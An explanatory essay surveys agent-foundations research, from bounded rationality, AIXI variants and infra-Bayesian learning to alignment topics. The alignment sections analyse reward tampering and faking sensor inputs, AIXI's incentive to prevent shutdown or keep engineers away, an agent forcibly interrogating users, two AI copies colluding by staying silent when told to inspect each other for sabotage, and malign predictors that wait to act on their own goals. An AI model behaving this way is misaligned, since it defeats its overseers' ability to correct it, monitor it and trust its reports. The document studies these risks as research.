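The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian turned a version of it into a precise standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They ask for the best program that a particular machine can run:

l* = arg max_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

Here L_M is the set of programs that fit on machine M, and V is the expected value of running program l on M in environment E. The environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that needs an hour to find the perfect move is useless with two minutes on the clock, and a cruder program may beat it. Russell and Subramanian believe, but say they cannot prove, that designs that would be perfect with enough time may be poor starting points for finding l*.

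This standard leaves nothing out, but it is hard to use. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that it moves the problem from the agent to the designer, who has to find the best program and may face the same paradoxes of self-reference. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a criticism that is easier to act on. Logical inductors respect limits on computation, but their theory gives no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. A theory that supplied both would let researchers skip any machine-learning experiment whose result it predicted.

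MIRI concedes that whatever makes a model impossible to run may also make it too different from what it is meant to explain, and that embedded agents have to solve different kinds of problems from approximate Bayesian updating.

Chess is a favourable example for the other side because practical chess programs still search a tree, only a smaller one. Reflective oracles have no obvious smaller version. An agent with an oracle can find the action probabilities of a far more complicated agent by asking it a few questions. A weak chess player may be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move, and the oracle model doesn't account for that kind of knowledge.

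The argument for starting without limits on computation is convincing, because a faster computer does not make up for a missing idea. But bounded agents may not need the ideas found this way. Whether they do depends on what happens when researchers try to put the limits back.

### Cutting AIXI down to size

AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, looks for the best policy among programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per decision. With each action, a program must also output an estimate of its future reward. Before AIXItl starts to act, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their future reward. At every time step, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Judged by the universal mixture, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has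 a short enough proof.

AIXItl takes about t · 2^l steps per decision. In theory, this is only a constant factor more than a single program takes, because 2^l does not grow as the agent runs. But a hundred characters of code take up 800 bits, and there are about 10^240 strings of that length, so AIXItl is computable but no closer to practical use than AIXI.

In 2011 Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng and colleagues gave up universality to build an agent that a computer can run. Like AIXI, the agent in their paper *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* plans using a weighted mixture of models, but both the models and the planning method are different. Its models are trees that predict the next bit from the last few bits. There are 458,330 such trees with a memory of up to five bits, and the number roughly squares with each extra bit. An existing compression method, context tree weighting, averages over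 all of them in time proportional to the length of the memory, and gives larger trees less weight. To plan, the agent simulates a sample of possible futures and runs more simulations of the actions that look promising.

Veness and colleagues gave the same agent several games without telling it the rules. It came close to the best possible score on most of the smaller ones, which included mazes, noughts and crosses, and a three-card form of poker. In a version of Pac-Man where the agent saw only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless.

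This result was respectable for 2011 and showed that AIXI's outline can guide a working design. But the agent could only learn patterns that fit in its short memory, so it lacked AIXI's most distinctive feature, a hypothesis class that includes every program. MIRI reports that DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which builds on AIXI, as one of four signs that the time was right to work on general AI. MIRI adds that DeepMind is not trying to implement AIXI.

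Reflective AIXI keeps the large hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter note that this agent has a stochastic "anytime algorithm" because one reflective oracle is limit-computable, and they suggest that the algorithm points to an effective way of approximating AIXI. As with any limit-computable method, the user never learns whether the current answer is good yet. AIXItl, by contrast, at least comes with an exact description of the programs it matches.

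### Programs that bid for control

Like Garrabrant and colleagues, Oesterheld and colleagues define a standard that a bounded reasoner can meet and then build a reasoner that meets it, instead of starting from an ideal agent and scaling it down.

At each step t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and gets a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also states an estimate e_t of the reward it will get. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

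- **No overestimation.** The average of e_t − r_t over the first T steps has no limit above zero as T grows.
- **Coverage.** A hypothesis may promise more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. The agent must then test it by following its recommendations, and on those tests the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit along the steps where the agent rejects it.

The agent can't satisfy coverage with low estimates, because some reliable hypothesis will then promise more than the agent estimated and pass its tests. When the agent's estimates are high, it has to earn what it estimated.

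The conditions work even when a problem refers to the agent itself. Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A on this problem, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice, so it would know that B was worth 1 if it was going to choose A, and 0 if it was going to choose B. Either way, no such agent can choose the better option. A boundedly rational inductive agent, however, can reject the hypothesis "choose A, expect 0.5" only finitely often, because A always pays 0.5. Its estimates must therefore settle at 0.5 or above, and it must earn that much on average. B pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent must choose A almost always.

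The same argument deals with the five-and-ten problem, where some logical inductors lead an agent to take the $5 forever. The recommendation to take the $10 comes with a higher promised reward, so the agent has to test it, and it then receives that reward. The argument seems less likely to work for Garrabrant's harder version, which adds a bonus for predictably taking the $5. An isolated test of taking the $5 earns hardly any bonus, so an agent that usually takes the $10 can meet both conditions without ever discovering that regularly taking the $5 pays more.

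Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by having it run an auction among hypotheses at every step. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward.

Suppose hypothesis X predicts a reward of 0.9 but earns 0.4, while hypothesis Y predicts 0.6 and earns it. If X starts with a wealth of 2, it wins three times and loses 0.5 each time. It then has only 0.5 left and can no longer outbid Y. But every hypothesis also receives a small allowance at each step, so X can eventually bid again. In one version, the ith hypothesis receives 1/(n · i²) at step n. If X is first on the list, the number of steps so far must then grow by about 22 per cent before each new test. X is tested infinitely often, but the tests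 become so rare that they have almost no effect on the agent's average reward.

The allowances also limit how far the agent can overestimate. No hypothesis's balance can fall below zero, so total estimates minus total rewards can never exceed the total allowance given out. This part of the theory does give a rate. After a million steps the total allowance is about 24, so the agent has overestimated by at most about 0.000024 per step on average.

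The main existence theorem covers any list of hypotheses that a program can write out, if each needs at most on the order of g(t) computing steps at time t. For any such list, some agent meets the standard in time of order g(t) · q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes. A second theorem shows that, except in trivial cases, no agent can do this within time g(t). Like AIXI, the agent is therefore always slightly more powerful than its hypotheses, but its guarantees hold even if those hypotheses include neither the agent itself nor the true world.

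The contrast with AIXItl's factor of 2^l arises because AIXItl runs all its programs from the first step, whereas the auction can admit them as slowly as q grows. So a good hypothesis far down the list may have to wait an enormous time for its first test.

Further theorems say what the agent learns to earn:

- If one option always pays at least L_t when chosen, and efficient programs can identify the option and calculate L_t, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L_t in the long run.
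- If an option's payoffs look random to efficient programs, the agent does at least as well as their mean. Offered a remote binary digit of π or a fixed payment, it learns to take the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above.

When two such agents play a game repeatedly, each eventually gets at least what it could guarantee against a hostile opponent. For any pattern of play that gives both more than this minimum, some pair of agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, these patterns include mutual cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues count this in the theory's favour because their agents care only about the current round. But the patterns also include some that are barely better than mutual defection, so the theorem predicts very little about any given pair.

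The theory's largest restriction is its focus on the current round, which means that its agents do not plan. Their estimates also need not be consistent with one another in the way a logical inductor's prices are, a gap that Oesterheld and colleagues list as an open question.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

A practical Bayesian agent can consider only a small class of hypotheses, and the real world will not be among them. Brittany Gelb gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from the flips so far, but the coin actually lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and its estimate takes longer to recover each time.

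Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Kosoy discussed it on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), objecting there that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis might state only that every even-numbered bit is 0. It then stands for the set Ψ of all probability distributions that fit this statement, whatever they imply about the odd bits. The agent values a plan by its worst expected result in the set:

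E_Ψ[f] = min_{μ ∈ Ψ} E_μ[f]

Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks one of them. The other player may decline to bet, but otherwise wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to whether his answer is right, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega asks one he will get wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round across all rounds. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set of distributions that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Under the worst of them, she would lose money on average by betting, so she declines.

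A Bayesian could escape by giving some weight to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions in this way. Gelb answers that Bob would then have to believe in an odd causal structure, in which Bob's answer affects whether it is right. A reader also objects that an agent can learn about things it cannot compute. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are very hard to compute in general, but querying the function once, on a network where every point connects to every other, shows which of the two it returns. The reply in the discussion is that such cases are rare and contrived, which seems right for a hypothesis class broad enough to describe the physical world.

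Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose a hidden switch is up or down, with unknown probability, and someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent gets 1 if the switch is up and 0 if it is down. On heads, it can take a sure 0.4 or a ticket that gives 1 if the switch is down and 0 if it is up. Before the toss, planning to take the ticket has an expected reward of 0.5 whichever way the switch is. Planning to take the 0.4 has an expected reward of only 0.2 if the switch is down, so the ticket is the better plan in the worst case. But once the coin lands heads, the ticket's worst case is 0, and the agent would switch to the sure 0.4.

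The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this. For each distribution, the agent records what it would have expected from the outcomes that did not happen. Here the agent adds 0.5 to both options if the switch is up, and nothing if the switch is down. The worst case is still 0.5 for the ticket and 0.2 for the sure payment, so the agent keeps to its plan.

Much of the recent work concerns how fast such agents can learn. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well what happens when the robot pushes an object, but the people in the house can only be described by a range of possible behaviour, which may depend on how the robot has treated them. Regret is the gap between the reward the robot gets and the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. For repeated tasks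 with finitely many states and actions, they reduced the bound on regret after T rounds from a multiple of T^(2/3) to a multiple of √T. Over a million rounds, the old bound averages a hundredth of its multiplier per round, and the new bound a thousandth. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one case. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that links an action to its average outcome. In its simpler form, the algorithm keeps a region of action–outcome pairs that it treats as possible. It plays the action with the highest worst-case reward in this region, and enlarges the region when the average result falls outside. This gives regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, in polynomial time. The AI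 model GPT-6 Astra, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, improved the bound to about √T, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

The result can fail if the problem changes slightly. If the outcomes form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Even an agent that already knew the true hypothesis would then find it hard to choose the best action. ARCHES called for this kind of information, which AIXI's theory cannot supply, but the results so far cover only a narrow class of problems.

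Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this type in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, for problems where the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. In one experiment, the agent chooses between two options. One usually gives a higher reward, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table shows the median regret of this agent and of a Bayesian agent that always takes the option with the higher expected reward.

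| Worlds that are risky | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong. When the world is mostly safe, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian's. That trade-off may be worthwhile where mistakes are irreversible, but the agent outperforms only in the worst case, as the paper's title specifies. The experiment also included the truth among the agent's hypotheses, so it did not test the situation that motivates the theory, in which the truth is missing from them.

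Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption, but it still requires at least one of the agent's partial descriptions to be both true and detailed enough to guarantee a worthwhile outcome. "Anything may happen" is always true, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Nobody yet knows whether descriptions of the real world can be both short enough to learn and detailed enough to be useful. Kosoy and Pathak nevertheless regard this kind of learning as necessary when agents interact. They consider the grain of truth problem still open because they do not think reflective oracles have provided the general and natural class of strategies they want.

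### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can also learn to imitate the universal mixture if it is trained to predict the output of randomly chosen programs. Average log loss is lowest when the network's predictions match those of the mixture that the programs came from, so a perfect learner would end up predicting as Solomonoff's method does. Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), using both transformers (the type of network behind large language models) and older designs. They had to stop each program after a limited number of steps, so the networks were learning a time-limited version of the mixture. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks. The full mixture can't be computed, so nobody can measure exactly how close the networks came to it.

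Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between their embedded Bayesian agents and AI agents built on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. Such an agent's history mixes its own text with users' replies and tool outputs, and one network predicts the next piece whatever its source. Unlike AIXI, the agent therefore predicts actions and percepts jointly. Meulemans and colleagues call their own agents an appealing "theoretical model organism" for these systems, much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about other animals.

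The resemblance is closest before developers apply reinforcement learning. According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers currently use the predictive network only as a starting point for a policy, which reinforcement learning then adjusts according to which past actions earned rewards. Their own agents use predictions to plan for a future that may differ from the past, because the other agents are learning too. Training a network to predict text also does not ensure the exact Bayesian updating and the grain of truth that their theorems assume.

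## What have these models contributed to AI alignment?

AIXI is useful to alignment researchers partly because no plan is too hard for it to find. Some objectives produce good behaviour only while the agent is too weak to discover a shortcut, and researchers can identify them by working out what an unlimited agent would do. The best-developed example of such a shortcut is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task.

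### Seizing the reward

AIXI's goal is to maximise a number it receives in its percepts. Its designers want the number to be high only when the task is going well, but the formula contains no such condition. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem in a simpler setting, a finite world whose next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action. The paper's formal results therefore don't cover the much larger class of environments that AIXI considers, but its basic argument applies to any agent that maximises a reward signal.

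In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the program that calculates the reward is faulty and gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change either number itself by stepping on certain tiles.

Suppose there is one rock and one diamond. The agent can get a reward of at most 1 per step under either the faulty program, by delivering only the rock, or the corrected program, by delivering only the diamond. If it changes the diamond's value to +1 and leaves the rock's value alone, it can deliver both and get 2. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive will therefore change only the diamond's value.

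One remedy is to have the agent score its predictions with its present reward program, as Dewey's agent does, so that rewriting the program gains it nothing. But the present version may be the faulty one, and whether the agent lets the user fix it depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour:

- An agent that foresees the effect of the correction expects to deliver the diamond afterwards, which its present program scores at −1. It avoids the user and delivers the rock.
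- An agent that ignores this effect plans as if it will pursue its present objective whatever happens. It sees no cost in walking past the user, so it does not avoid the correction, and it then delivers the diamond.

Everitt and colleagues reach these conclusions by drawing diagrams of what affects what. If no path runs from an action, through the reward program, to the quantity the agent maximises, the agent has no reason to tamper with the program, however capable it is. If there is such a path, the agent may or may not have a reason to tamper.

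Real systems could easily break the assumptions behind the diagrams. One assumption is that the reward program affects nothing except the agent's choices. If other agents can read the program, an agent might rewrite it to look like a more cooperative partner. For the agent that foresees corrections, the program must also carry no information about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

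An agent could instead treat the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can. However, it might interrogate the user by force, since it values the information. It relies on its designer's assumptions about how people express their goals, and it can't check those assumptions because it never observes the true reward. If the assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a correction that it should accept.

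Another proposal avoids that problem by choosing a harmless policy in advance, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts which reward program the user would have given it under that policy, and maximises that program's score. The agent's actual behaviour can't change which program that is, but the agent has to predict accurately what would have happened.

Even if one of these agents leaves the reward program alone, it may still be unsafe, because it could falsify the program's inputs, for example by putting a picture of diamonds in front of a camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

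### Correction and shutdown

The idea of an agent that ignores the effect of corrections comes from earlier work on interruption. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act in the way that would be best if there were no interruptions. Everitt and colleagues point out that this definition leaves the agent's incentives unclear, and they use their diagrams to clarify them. They also suggest that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best actions will follow it, may naturally ignore interruptions, while some versions of SARSA, which uses the actions the agent really takes, may learn to avoid them.

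AIXI resembles the first kind of agent in that it cannot represent an edit to its code as a change in what it will choose. But it can learn that its rewards fall after engineers visit, which gives it a reason to keep the engineers away.

Shutdown is easier to analyse, because Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI acts as though death gives zero reward. It therefore has a reason to prevent an expected shutdown if its other rewards are positive, and to cause one if they are all negative. Operators want an agent that leaves the decision to them, and adding a constant to the rewards won't produce one.

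This does not prove that AIXI would resist being switched off in practice. AIXI would resist only if it expected the shutdown, and its estimate of the chance of death on the path it follows tends to zero. An operator who relied on this would be depending on the agent not to foresee the shutdown.

### Reasoners inside the prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal mixture might be "malign", meaning that some of its hypotheses contain intelligent beings who try to manipulate whoever uses it. The argument goes as follows:

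1. Some very short programs generate whole universes. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the Game of Life as an example of simple rules with rich results.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and acquire vast computing power.
3. Some of them want to influence other universes, and realise that people there may base important decisions on the universal mixture.
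4. They simulate everything such a person would observe up to an important decision, and then change what happens next.
5. The program "run that universe and print the data from this simulation" has therefore predicted every observation correctly. It keeps its weight relative to the truth until the decision, when it pulls the prediction the way the simulators want.

Nothing passes between the universes. The simulators have influence only because the predictor considers their universe as a hypothesis.

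The strength of this influence depends on the programs' relative lengths. If the simulators' program is 10 bits longer than the true one, it has about a thousandth of the true program's weight and hardly affects the prediction. If it is 10 bits shorter, it has 99.9 per cent of the two programs' combined weight.

The simulators' program might be shorter because the true program must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. A robot's camera is only one of countless possible places, most of them in dust clouds or inside stars. The simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions, so their program can omit much of this description.

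*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a partial change of position after discussions with other researchers. Wyeth had rejected the argument because the mixture seemed to reason correctly. On that view, if simple hypotheses imply that we may be in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too, so there is no attack. But we know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, whereas the mixture has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer. It treats its own situation as an unlikely coincidence, which may make it give too much weight to hypotheses that involve simulators.

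Wyeth still lists many obstacles for the simulators. Their universe has to be simple, and life has to evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. They have to care about worlds they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rivals, although none of them can compute the mixture they all want to influence.

The simulators must also choose targets. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* describes one strategy, which is to sample civilisations that use the mixture, then favour those whose version of it gives the simulators' own universe a high probability and whose predictions are most valuable to corrupt. The simulators can at least skip data streams that nobody uses for decisions, which is a reply to the objection that they know nothing about which stream is ours and so need as many bits to guess it as the true program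 does.

The simulators also lose influence over time, because each important decision that passes without interference lowers the weight of the programs that predicted interference. Wyeth expects the mixture to learn eventually that no one is interfering, but perhaps only after many years.

One reader of Wyeth's post suggests that the mixture's bound on total error offers protection, even in a version that limits the programs' length and running time. Another replies that the bound doesn't control when the errors happen. If the true program and the simulators' program have equal weight and agree until the decisive step, the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of 1/2 and incurs one bit of log loss. A bound of 100 bits allows that, even if the one mistake is disastrous.

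Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives an argument that doesn't use the universal mixture. If civilisations simulate each pivotal decision millions of times, then anyone who faces such a decision is probably in a simulation, whatever method of prediction they use. If that is right, replacing the mixture wouldn't remove the problem.

Wyeth guesses that the mixture is probably not malign in practice, and is unsure whether the question matters for alignment. That doubt is justified, because the argument relies on a long chain of assumptions about other universes. The point about timing is stronger, because it applies to any predictor chosen for its past accuracy. A program with a perfect record may have goals of its own and wait for the right moment to act on them, like the mesa-optimizers that Demski and Garrabrant describe.

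### Copies that predict one another

A developer might ask two copies of an AI model to inspect each other's work for sabotage. If the payoffs match those of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, with silence as cooperation and reporting as defection, copies that follow causal decision theory report each other and the inspection works. Copies that follow evidential decision theory cooperate if each is confident enough that the other will make the same choice, which here means colluding against the developer by staying silent.

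One precaution is to make the inspector less similar to the system it inspects. Resolution, an alignment non-profit launched in 2026, plans to have AI models check their work against models from another family. The two should then be less likely to make the same choice for the same reasons, although models from different families may still be alike if their training was similar.

Copies that reason causally can still collude if they meet repeatedly. If they care enough about later rounds, permanent silence can be an equilibrium, and the convergence theorem for agents with a shared reflective oracle doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Short tests may also miss collusion. In the earlier example of identical agents who did not know they were identical, both defected for two rounds and cooperated from the third.

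These results suggest what to test in real models, such as whether a model acts differently when it believes the other player is a copy, but they don't show how real models would behave. Much theoretical work also remains. For example, Wyeth expects that agents playing against copies of themselves would need a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle, but has not studied one.

Wyeth also proposes using reflective oracles to model a person and an equally capable AI system that tries to learn what the person wants. Wyeth considers the oracles a reasonable model of how agents reason about equal or weaker agents, so the oracles are better suited to modeling how a powerful AI system reasons about its overseer than how the overseer reasons about the system.

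### Do real systems resemble the ideals?

Sceptics of agent foundations, as MIRI calls this line of research, doubt that intelligence has a precise mathematical theory. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for evolutionary fitness, which depends on an organism's whole body and environment. Biology would still make little sense without the concept of fitness. If intelligence is more like fitness than momentum, a perfectly rational agent may be as ill-defined as a perfectly fit animal, and studying idealised agents would reveal little about the AI systems that people build.

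Defenders reply that biologists needed the theory of evolution even though they can't calculate an animal's fitness, and that a rough theory of rational agents could be just as valuable. They add that although the research inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory, logical induction replaced part of that ideal with something a computer can do.

The sceptics answer that engineers can build on a theory only if its predictions are precise. Satellite navigation, for instance, depends on relativity. But studying animals that have taken an antidepressant is a better way to learn how it works than starting from a general theory of evolutionary fitness.

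This dispute matters more for some of the contributions to alignment than for others. The argument about reward tampering holds for any sufficiently capable agent that maximises a signal, however messy its reasoning. The malign-prior argument depends on the exact weights of a mixture that no one can compute, so its relevance to a trained neural network is much less clear.

### Outside reviews and MIRI's change of course

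In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best recent work, four of them on logical uncertainty. Its technical advisers and eight outside academics mostly found the work they reviewed non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

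The outside academics did not see logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers the academics did see had led directly to logical induction. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, and in explaining the decision it cited a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher.

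Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, remained doubtful. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), he accepted much of the case for the research, agreeing that designers who don't understand how an AI system should reason will make mistakes, and that even small mistakes in a powerful system could be catastrophic. But he knew of no complete mathematical description like AIXI that had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had called AIXI a source of inspiration.

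Dewey estimated that if there were little other alignment research, mature research of this kind would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered the estimate to about 10 per cent because of other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Even a 10 per cent chance could justify some funding, because the possible harm from unaligned AI is so large.

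MIRI later moved away from this research. It focused on agent foundations from 2013 until 2017, when its main effort shifted to more engineering-heavy alignment work. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and started turning to policy and public communication in 2023. In August 2024, Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the Agent Foundations team.

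MIRI's reason, unlike its critics', was its conclusion that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster (MIRI, 2024). It now considers an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspend development of the most advanced AI. In a 2025 discussion of MIRI's fundraising, one employee, speaking personally, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

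### Short forecasts and automated proofs

Much of the work on embedded Bayesian agents, self-trust and infra-Bayesianism dates from 2025 and 2026, after MIRI's team closed. In 2026 Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni in a new agent foundations team at Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The team's first projects are about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory.

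The team shares some of its critics' pessimism about timing. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), Gillen writes that this work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Gillen thinks that delaying or stopping the race to build superintelligence is generally a higher priority, but that it is still worthwhile to keep adding to what alignment will eventually need.

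Resolution hopes to gain time by using AI to do much of the research. It argues that theory makes automation safer because proofs help researchers tell real progress from apparent progress. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, and GPT-6 Astra has already improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound.

That bound was a precise problem before the model started work on it, but many central questions about embedded agents, such as how an agent should reason about actions it will not take, are not precise. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current AI models judge such choices less well than the best human researchers. It also isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against their users. AI provers could therefore speed up the technical parts of agent foundations considerably without clearing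 up its basic confusions.

Automation could also speed up the development of the systems that alignment researchers worry about. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo respects Resolution's search for deep theories of intelligence, and reports moving towards more foundational questions than expected. But Ngo fears that a system that could automate alignment research would be very similar to one that automates research into making AI more capable. Gillen had a similar worry before joining Resolution, but guesses that it will use existing AI capabilities without doing research that might improve them.
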